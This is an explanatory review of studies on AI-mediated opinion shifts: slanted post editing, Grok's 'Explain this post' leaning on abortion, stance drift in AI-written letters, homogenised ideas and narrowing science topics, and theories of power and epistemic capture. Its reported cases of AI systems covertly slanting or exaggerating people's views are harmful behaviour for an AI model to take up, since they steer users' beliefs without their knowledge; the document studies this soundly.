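In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary AI editing introduces a slant. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute, presented the work at two workshops of the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They gave arguments and old Twitter posts on 13 contested topics to nine AI models and asked for new or improved posts that kept the writer's voice and meaning. Five automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

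All the models introduced a slant, usually in similar directions. Their edits tended to be for gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026). More emphatic writing can't explain this by itself, because it would move supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

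The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited. Their stated opinions of atheism were positive, for example, but their edits tended to push posts against it. Asking a model for its views could therefore miss the slant in its editing.

The classifiers labeled about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly, and they might mistake some features of polished prose for support. But when the researchers told the models to adopt more conservative viewpoints, the slant on abortion weakened and eventually reversed, which suggests that the scores track opinion. A bigger limitation is that no users took part, since real writers can reject an edit. LinkedIn also withdrew its post-improvement feature in 2026, after offering it for more than two years.

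### The AI as an invisible neighbour

To estimate what such edits would do to a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a well-established model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an initial opinion and keeps returning to it to some extent. In every round, their new opinion is:

new opinion = s × initial opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here s is stubbornness, between 0 and 1, and the average gives more weight to more influential contacts. The AI changes every post before anyone reads it:

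opinion in the edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The number m, also between 0 and 1, measures how much of the writer's opinion remains after an edit. The AI's neutral point, ν, is the one opinion it leaves unchanged. Each edit pulls a post towards ν, so the AI acts like an extra neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes their mind.

Suppose residents' opinions of the reservoir average 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8, and m is 0.9. The average edit then moves a post by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.03. But readers absorb the change and write their next posts from a slightly shifted position, which the AI edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, opinions eventually settle, and the average has moved by:

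total shift = (1 − s) ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)] × average shift from one edit

With s = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.9, so a shift of 0.03 becomes 0.086 and the average opinion settles at about 0.59. With s = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.91, so people's attachment to their initial opinions slightly dampens the effect. The AI can't pull people's average opinion beyond the AI's neutral point, however open-minded they are.

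If everyone reads everyone else's posts, the AI in this model moves all opinions by the same amount, which shifts the average but leaves the differences between them unchanged. Narrowing occurs when people are in separate groups. Suppose one group averages 0.25, another averages 0.75, and each reads only its own members' posts. Without AI, the groups would stay at those averages. If the same AI edits both groups' posts with s = 0.2, the averages settle at 0.41 and 0.76, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.36.

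Some people would welcome this convergence. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI-mediated messages can make people less likely to sort themselves into groups by opinion. The worry about capture is that the groups in this example converge because of a third party's slant, without either hearing the other's reasons.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, using the slants they had measured in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit. The effect was strongest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Results for Facebook and Google Plus networks were similar.

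The figure of 8.9 is a maximum across many settings, not a forecast. The network's connections were real, but the researchers assigned opinions at random. They also assumed that users of the AI accepted every edit and that people had no news or events to react to. Other researchers have tested the underlying opinion model on human groups, but this study did not measure a real network before and after AI editing.

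### Grok's explanations of other people's posts

A platform can also influence opinion by explaining posts to their readers. X has an "Explain this post" button that makes Grok add context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They generated three claims per post, repeated this five times, and used GPT-5.4 to classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

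For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. After adjustment for repeated claims about the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a margin of error from 9 to 38 points.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the slant in the context that readers received came from a one-line guideline that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" and mentioned neither abortion nor politics. Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers think existing EU law is unlikely to address this sort of bias.

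The audit recorded which side each claim supported, but didn't check whether the claim was true or what it left out. It also covered only one topic and used posts from 2016. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that all AI systems share the same slant. The editing models tended to shift posts towards supporting abortion, while Grok's context leaned against it. On a network where people used both, the two effects might partly cancel out.

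### Moderate views that come out as strong ones

Both people in a conversation may now use AI, as when a resident has it write a letter to the council and an official has it summarise the letter. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested how accurately this process conveys a position. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument for that position. A second copy of the model, which saw only the proposition and the argument, then had to identify the position.

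None of the nine models preserved the original position in more than 70% of cases. GPT-4.1 did best at 69%, and the newer GPT-5.4 reached 59%. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong positions, but it preserved "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" 14%, usually replacing them with their stronger versions.

Suppose 100 residents hold views on a fuel tax, with 20 in each of the five positions. If GPT-5.4 wrote their letters and then read them, at least 72 residents would appear to hold a strong view, when only 40 actually do. The average might barely change, but an official would see a town with far fewer moderates than it really has. This also reduces variety, though it makes people look more divided rather than more alike.

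GPT-5.4's overall score rose to 78% when it had to check its work and reason for longer. To find out where the errors arose, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to read 100 of its arguments about whether society should abandon AI. Most readers thought that each of the 20 arguments meant to agree actually disagreed, so the model had reversed the position while writing. When the model was supposed to disagree moderately, people recognised the disagreement as moderate, but the model exaggerated it in the reading step.

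The test probably overstates the problem for everyday letters, because the model started from a bare label, whereas a resident would usually provide some reasons or a draft. Most people would also notice if a letter argued for the opposite side, but they are less likely to object to one that makes their case a little more strongly than they would have.

Like most of the persuasion experiments, this study and the one on edited posts measured people's positions rather than the considerations behind them. If a resident wrote that a reservoir makes sense only after the company has fixed its leaks, and got back a paragraph simply in favour, neither study would record that the condition about leaks had been dropped. Liu and colleagues suggest extending their method to framing and emphasis, which would come much closer to testing capture.

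### Comparing the feedback loop with editing

The feedback loop needs more conditions than editing does. Developers have to keep training models on what users believe, and users and models have to give each other's beliefs enough weight without recognizing the circularity. Editing needs only widespread use and a similar slant across the tools people use. It could also have an effect immediately, whereas the loop needs several generations of models.

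The loop would be harder to reverse than the editing. In Qiu and colleagues' model, once the loop passes the threshold, confidence is too high for new evidence to shift the belief. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' main model, people never lose their initial opinions, so if the platform switched off the editor, their views would return to where they would have been without it. Editing would then fail the requirement that capture lasts, at least for people who already had an opinion. Someone who first learned about the reservoir from edited posts might have no earlier view to return to.

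The loop could also lock in almost any belief, depending on what people thought at the start, while an editor pulls everyone towards its own neutral point. That makes editing easier to audit, because researchers can measure an editor's slant by giving it posts to edit, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. To detect the loop, they have to follow models and users over time.

The two could also reinforce each other if developers trained new models on edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues kept their AI fixed, so they did not test this. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated how retraining could affect writing style. Its 100 simulated authors lost variety when they wrote with a shared model, and lost it faster and further when the model kept learning from their texts. In both cases variety levelled off instead of disappearing. Personalisation preserved more of it, with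 the diversity score rising from 0.057 to 0.171 as the model learned more from each author and less from the group. These results may not apply to beliefs, because people can express very different opinions in the same style.

An experiment that randomly assigned individuals to use AI or not would underestimate both effects, because people without the editor would still read posts by people who had it, and everyone's conversations could train the same model. A better design would randomly assign whole communities, such as towns or workplaces that rarely communicate with one another, to get an editing tool or not. After several months, researchers would compare how much opinions varied within and between communities and which considerations people listed. Testing the feedback loop would require a developer willing to train two versions of a model, one with its users' conversations and one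 without, and give them to different communities.

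## Are ideas and research topics becoming more alike?

In experiments, AI help usually improves each person's work and makes different people's work more alike. In science, papers that use AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers, but it isn't clear that AI is the cause. These findings concern what people write and publish, and someone who hands in a conventional idea may still have others in mind.

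### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

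Access to five ideas from AI raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing. But stories written with access to AI were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of similarity scores in the unaided group. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers end up with less variety.

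A 2025 reanalysis of earlier ChatGPT experiments found much stronger overlap. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with someone else's, while Penn Today reports that all the ideas from people without AI were unique. The overlap may have been so high because having to use a brick and a fan leaves fewer options than a free choice of story.

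*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six such comparisons with 1,017 participants. AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 SD, with a margin of error from 0.40 to 1.33. That would be a large effect, but the estimate rests on only six comparisons, which are too few to show which tasks or models reduce diversity most.

### How variety changes as more people use AI

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) divides diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly they occur) and disparity (how different they are). If a council receives 100 letters about a reservoir, 99 about dry summers and one about leaking mains, the balance is very poor, but the one letter may be enough for the council to start asking about leaks.

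Most experiments compare a group in which everyone can use AI with one in which nobody can. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out what happens in between. They define diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, both pieces come from AI users with probability x², both come from people working alone with probability (1 − x)², and otherwise there is one of each. So:

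diversity = (1 − x)² × difference among people working alone + x² × difference among AI users + 2x(1 − x) × difference between the two groups

Suppose a council asks for ideas on saving water. Two ideas from people working alone differ by 0.6 on average, two ideas from AI users by 0.3, and one idea from each group by 0.7.

| Share of people using AI | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.62 |
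| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

With these invented numbers, the first AI users add a little variety because their ideas differ from everyone else's. Variety falls later, when most people draw on the same source, so a study of early adopters could miss the decline.

In Nguyen and colleagues' own data, diversity generally fell as people used AI more. They collected short stories and answers to puzzles such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a cloud drifting across the galaxy, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three typical answers from the AI, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, all involved dark matter moving across the galaxy. Diversity fell most steeply when people simply copied the AI. When a person edited the AI's draft, or the AI polished a person's draft, the results were more varied than the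 AI's own answers but less varied than those of people working alone. Using several models and personas, and letting people exchange ideas with the AI, reduced the loss.

### Different assistants, similar answers

Meincke, one of the researchers behind the toy reanalysis, told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be "foolish not to try five models" when brainstorming. Using several models helps only if they produce different ideas.

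In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions from WildChat conversations, 50 times each. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical meaning. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

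*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that part of this similarity is to be expected, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what one would expect from models that express different ideas. Shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity, though, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did.

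Counting ideas directly gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

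Switching assistants may therefore change the verdict, as on sanctuary cities, without widening the range of ideas much. Changing the prompt may help more. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and users have to suspect that an answer is conventional before they ask for another. Creative writing was also the largest category in the collection Jiang and colleagues drew on, so these results are only indirect evidence about answers on public issues.

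### The range of topics in science

Scientists decide what is worth studying, and they leave a public record of their choices. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained for the task identified 310,957 of the papers (0.75%) as using AI.

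Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier. To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field and calculated for each sample:

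knowledge extent = distance from the sample's centre to its most distant paper

After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine a sample's extent, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed more concentration among AI papers.

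The abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. Adding AI papers to the literature can't remove topics from it. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists took up AI projects in place of more varied work. The career advantages give them a reason to do so, but the study doesn't show how often they do.

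*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a larger gap using a simpler measure, the share of papers on the five most popular topics. In most fields, that share was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI. Papers that used other methods were no more concentrated than papers that reported no methods, so the pattern is not just a feature of technical research.

### Does AI cause the narrowing?

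Hao and colleagues found that AI use was most common in areas with abundant data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. AI may draw scientists away from questions with little data, or scientists who already worked on data-rich questions may have been the first to find AI useful. In the second case, AI papers would cluster even if nobody had changed topic. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow scientists before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar colleagues who did not. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, those who used AI were still more productive and more cited, but the team acknowledges that it can't fully establish cause.

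Most of the AI in their data was also very different from an assistant. It included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which classify data or make predictions from it but don't suggest what to study. Their preliminary results for the chatbot era were consistent with the earlier pattern. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) looked for changes after 2022 and found no clear narrowing in subfields that had used more AI before then. The range of knowledge that their papers cited hardly changed relative to other subfields, and their contributors' previous work may have become broader. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest change in either direction.

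A more direct test is to let AI propose the research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with corresponding papers by human scientists in 12 fields. The AI's ideas covered a narrower range in every field except mathematics, and stayed closer to existing work in all 12. Scientists' own choices can't explain this result, but it only shows what AI would propose on its own, and scientists who use such a system can still reject its ideas.

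### Scientific monocultures

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could create two kinds of monoculture in science in their influential paper *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to the same disease. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI. In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces people with different backgrounds, for example when researchers use simulated survey respondents, and its own standpoint appears neutral.

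Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists may fail to notice the loss, because AI can give them an illusion of understanding. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. For instance, a team with decades of rainfall records might predict a reservoir's water level very accurately but never study the old mains, which have no sensors. Such an illusion is very close to epistemic capture. Hao and colleagues' results fit the claim that scientists' questions are narrowing, but they contain no evidence on whether scientists have such illusions.

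Monocultures also make errors harder to remove. If n studies have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, then:

typical error of the average = typical error of one study × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If errors are independent, as in the lock-in model, averaging 100 estimates of the town's leaks cuts a typical error of 10 percentage points to about 1. If the correlation between errors (r) is 0.25, perhaps because every team uses the same AI tool, the average is typically off by about 5 points, and averaging 1,000 estimates would barely reduce that.

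*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes shared errors of this kind in a mathematical model of research. In the model, knowledge improves at first as AI's share of the work grows, because faster research cancels out random error. It then declines as shared errors and unpublished null results accumulate. The best outcome comes from a mixture of human and AI research, with less AI in fields that already have many studies. This conclusion depends on AI's errors being more alike than people's, and teams that used different tools and data could make AI's errors less alike.

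### When AI could increase variety

Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the same process can narrow the range of ideas within individual fields and widen it overall. Specialists in different fields struggle to read one another's work. AI puts their jargon into common language, which loses some distinctions but helps ideas spread between fields. In one of his examples, a city planner asks an assistant to explain research on fungal networks as if it described a transit system, and gets ideas about backup routes.

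On this theory, ideas should become more alike when people use AI for things they can already do, such as routine legal drafting, and accept its first answer. Ideas should become more varied when AI gives people something they lack, such as access to a distant field, and they question, select and rework its output. The net effect depends on how common and how influential each kind of use is. Nobody has measured that, so for now almost any overall result would fit the theory.

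Some of Ghafouri's evidence for the optimistic side is weaker than it looks. He cites experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung in which ChatGPT made people's ideas more creative, but these are the experiments whose reanalysis found the overlapping toys. The ideas were individually better but less varied as a group. He also cites simulations in which AI agents made uniform content more varied and diverse content less varied. Assistants could plausibly do the same. They might add a consideration or two in a town where everyone repeats the water company's phrases, and remove some in a town with a lively dispute.

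*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research that uses AI tends to combine existing knowledge in more unusual ways and to score higher on the novelty of what it studies. This is compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues, because papers can each combine fields in a new way and still concentrate on the same data-rich problems. AI may also not be the cause of the novelty, since scientists who like unusual combinations may be quicker to adopt it.

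### Do people still have other ideas?

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on whether paying people to be original makes their work less similar. If people produced similar work because they had run out of other ideas, paying them should make little difference. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half the participants had a chat assistant running on GPT-5 mini. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality compared with other participants, and the other half for technical quality.

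The assistant's full drafts were very similar, and its stories often opened with "I woke up". Most people with the assistant asked for at least one full draft, but they rarely submitted it unchanged, and their edits restored much of the variety. People who could earn the originality bonus kept using the assistant but copied less of its text, and their pitches were more varied than those of AI users rewarded for quality. Their stories were also more varied, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the sameness in other experiments may therefore reflect a lack of effort, since many participants have no reason to stand out. A resident writing to the council also has no reason to stand out, and may just want a clear letter.

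Even with the bonus, AI users wrote less varied texts than people who worked alone. Users with more AI experience relied more on the AI's suggestions and produced more similar work. The story writers had up to five minutes to plan before they saw the assistant, so that experiment is better evidence of how AI affects the writing of a story than of where the idea comes from.

A stricter test of whether AI narrows thinking is to look at the ideas people produce after they stop using it. Ghafouri describes preregistered experiments in which people who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later produced fewer ideas on their own, and ideas more similar in style, than people who had not. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which the similarity persisted after the AI help ended. These findings suggest that the effect can extend to people's own thinking, although people whose ideas are similar in style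 may still take different considerations into account.

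## When does steering attention become capture?

Every answer leaves something out. A teacher chooses a dozen topics for the term, an editor chooses what goes on the front page, and a search engine chooses which ten pages to list first. A resident who asks an assistant about a reservoir also wants it to choose, because a list of everything relevant would be useless. So selection isn't wrong in itself, and an experiment showing that a selection changed people's minds doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged them. Capture must differ from ordinary selection in some other way, perhaps in whose purposes the selection serves, how hard it is to get around, or whether people would accept it if they knew about it.

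Political scientists argued over much the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to explain why some towns never discussed certain issues.

### Issues that never come up

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that power includes the ability to confine public decisions to "safe" issues. They called this nondecision-making, in which a town's values, rules and power relations stop a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. They said this was overlooked by a common way of studying power at the time, which was to see whose side won when people openly disagreed.

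One of their examples comes from a study of a small town given the name Springdale. The school administrators had complaints, but rural values dominated the town, which settled everything by unanimous vote and had few professionals among its leaders. The administrators could guess how the town would receive a complaint, so they kept quiet. No official ruled against them, and a researcher who studied only the town's decisions would have found no conflict.

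Bachrach and Baratz use the word "power" only for cases in which someone gives in for fear of a penalty. An assistant has no penalties to threaten, so in their terms its effect on users is authority, influence or manipulation. Suppose a water company's assistant openly recommends the reservoir. The resident is responding to authority if they agree because the recommendation seems reasonable by their own values, and to influence if they don't find it reasonable but go along because they look up to the company. Either way, they know what the company wants. A manipulator disguises the demand so that people don't know anyone wants anything from them. The company would be manipulating the resident if it secretly told the assistant to avoid the subject of leaks.

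An unintended omission fits none of these descriptions. It is closer to nondecision-making, which can happen without anyone intending it. But *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises that idea for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The two are just as hard to tell apart in an assistant, because an assistant told to avoid the leaks and one that never learned about them might give the same five bullet points.

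The theory also applies only when somebody has a grievance. If a researcher can find no open or hidden conflict, Bachrach and Baratz presume that people agree. Unlike the school administrators, who knew what they wanted, a resident who has never heard of the leaks has no grievance to keep quiet about.

### Power over what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (2005, first published in 1974) that the most effective power prevents conflict from arising by shaping people's perceptions and preferences until they think the way things are is natural or see no alternative to it. By his definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests, whether or not B notices.

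His main evidence is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and dominated, did not do so until 1962. The company hardly took part in the debate. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing, and for years the company's reputation alone kept the issue from coming up. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution got less attention where industry had a reputation for power. It also tended to get less attention where business development was a prominent local concern, so one issue could displace another.

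Comparing the cities gives some idea of what people in Gary would have done otherwise. Lukes holds that any claim about power needs such a counterfactual and a mechanism that explains why it didn't happen.

He also limits the claim to those who could have acted differently, because to call something an exercise of power is to hold someone responsible for it. If they didn't know the consequences, they must have been able to find out. A drug company that fails to test a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not do so before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

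### Who decides what people's interests are?

If Lukes is right, people can be content with an arrangement that harms them, but his critics asked who is entitled to say so. Nelson Polsby had already complained that a researcher who assigns "real" interests to people can accuse anyone who disagrees of false consciousness, and that no evidence could then refute the theory. Ted Benton objected that somebody still has to judge what people would want under conditions that may never exist. It is also unclear how much of A's power over B must be withdrawn before B's choices count as B's own, and whether they do if a third party also influences B. Colin Hay thought Lukes's view condescending because it places an enlightened academic above deluded citizens.

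Lukes first replied that the person subject to power, not the person exercising it or the researcher, decides what their own real interests are by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy. He later cited women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members soon stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. In the second edition he concedes that people have many conflicting interests and that no single list of real interests will settle every dispute. By "false consciousness" he means only the power to mislead others, which is always partial. People can also see through an arrangement and still go along with it because they benefit from it.

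These replies don't fully answer Benton, since someone still has to decide when conditions are autonomous enough. But a claim of epistemic capture requires much less than Lukes's argument does. The resident only has to be someone who would consider the leaks relevant, which we can test by telling them about the leaks. Nobody has to know whether the reservoir is in the resident's interest. Polsby's worry still applies in a milder form, because there are endless things the resident hasn't thought of and somebody has to choose which to mention. The choice is less arbitrary if it is based on considerations that other people in the town, or in similar towns, have actually raised.

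### Control over one's own beliefs

Philosophers have described what people lose in such cases as epistemic agency, their control over how they form and revise their beliefs. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) lists three ways AI can weaken it. Someone may use AI to manipulate people's beliefs. AI may help create epistemic bubbles, in which people don't hear relevant voices. And it may make statistical knowledge the default, so that people always have a correlation at hand and don't look for the cause.

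Coeckelbergh's example is Claire, who grew up among white supremacists and now wants to give up their beliefs. Nothing prevents her from doing so. But if racists target her with propaganda, her feeds contain only familiar voices, and she keeps seeing correlations between skin colour and success, changing her beliefs takes more effort than keeping them. He compares this to nudging, as when a supermarket changes what people buy by rearranging its shelves without removing anything.

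This suggests that influence is worrying when it makes beliefs harder to revise. That criterion works less well for capture, because Claire already wants to revise her beliefs, whereas the resident has no doubts about their view of the reservoir and so never finds out whether it would be hard to revise.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, give a more exact account. They say that a person offloads a belief onto an AI system when three conditions hold:

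1. **Uptake.** The person believes the claim at least partly because of the AI's output. Its framing can be enough, if it affects which considerations seem important.
2. **Formation.** The person reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. **Integration.** The belief persists and guides the person in later situations.

In one example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests the upmarket supermarket Waitrose. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to look and feel like part of a "posh" set, although their own values would have led them to the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had compared prices and quality and left the choice to the newcomer, the newcomer would have offloaded only the search. Guingrich and colleagues' formal definition requires all three conditions, but they also say that the first two may be enough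 and that offloading comes in degrees.

The three conditions describe dependence well, but they don't establish that it is bad. Someone who learns from an assistant that a gas leak is dangerous, opens the windows, and remembers the advice for life meets all three. Guingrich and colleagues also contrast offloading with delegation, in which a person has the AI collect the arguments for and against a policy and then decides for themselves. They consider delegation safer because the person still makes the final decision. But the resident in the bus lane example delegated in this way and never considered the disabled parking. Letting an AI choose which considerations a person sees may therefore contribute to capture as much as letting it decide for them.

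### Control over attention

Some philosophers think a person's attention can be at fault even when all their beliefs are true. Jessie Munton has argued that prejudice can consist entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. Someone might believe only accurate things about a group and still be prejudiced, because a few of those things come to mind whenever they meet a member. Munton's account explains how three accurate statements about a bus lane could leave a person with a distorted view, but it provides no way to determine how much prominence each consideration deserves.

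Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, offer something measurable. They define attentional agency as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. A platform serves its users' attention ("pull") as well as the interests of advertisers and others who want to be noticed ("push"). In simplified form:

pull = value to the user of what the platform shows ÷ value of the best selection it could have shown

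Suppose an answer has room for three considerations, and the estimated values to a resident, based on the assistant's data, are 9 for leaks, 8 for dry summers, 6 for bills and 5 for farms. The best answer covers leaks, dry summers and bills, for a total of 23. If the assistant leaves out the leaks and includes farms instead, the total is 19, so pull is 19 ÷ 23, or 83%. If it did this because a sponsor wanted the leaks kept quiet, the resident would lose 17% of the estimated value of the best answer.

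But Wojtowicz and colleagues define the best selection by what the platform already knows about the user's preferences. If nothing in its data suggested that the resident would care about leaks, the same answer would score 100%. The measure could therefore detect a sponsor's interference but miss an unintentional omission. Its estimate of what people value is also based on their behaviour, which may reflect years of similar selections.

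### Four tests

None of these theories settles every case, but together they suggest four practical tests:

1. **Endorsement.** Would the person accept the influence if somebody explained it to them?
2. **Deliberation.** Does it move people's views in the way that informed discussion would?
3. **Access.** Can the person easily reach the alternatives?
4. **Independence.** Does the person have other sources that don't make the same errors?

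The endorsement test follows Lukes in leaving the judgement to the person affected. One can apply it by showing people what an assistant left out and asking whether they mind. But years of influence may have shaped the standards they judge by. People also judge poorly before anyone explains how a system is steering them. Most users of a slanted autocomplete, for example, called its suggestions balanced. And much depends on how the omission is explained. A resident might accept an answer described as "the assistant kept it short" but resent the same answer described as "the assistant left out the leaks."

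Access is easier to check because it can be measured by the number of clicks or questions between a user and a missing consideration. But easy access helps little if people have no reason to look. Almost nobody opens the sources behind an AI summary, and a resident can't search for a problem they don't know exists. Still, nobody should have to read every opposing view before relying on an answer.

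Independence has a similar weakness. Sources are easy to count, but different assistants often produce similar ideas, so consulting five may add little to consulting one. Independent sources can also be less reliable, as with a local rumour that didn't come from a language model. A person who relies on one excellent source might be better informed than someone who relies on six bad ones.

### How closely AI conversations match deliberation

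The deliberation test has the best evidence behind it. It relies on deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think with enough time and information. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again.

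*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the effects of AI conversations with those of four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. The benchmark has 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics concern how chatbots should behave, and the others cover taxes, benefits, energy and voting, with proposals such as a wealth tax and making election day a national holiday.

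The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the US, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation. About three-quarters discussed the topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, and the rest talked to one of the same models about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. In the policy discussions, which lasted ten minutes on average, the only instruction in the system prompt was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

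Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot questions, and did not appear among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 less favourably than the others on most measures.

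The AI conversations did not bring people closer together, however, as the polls had.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

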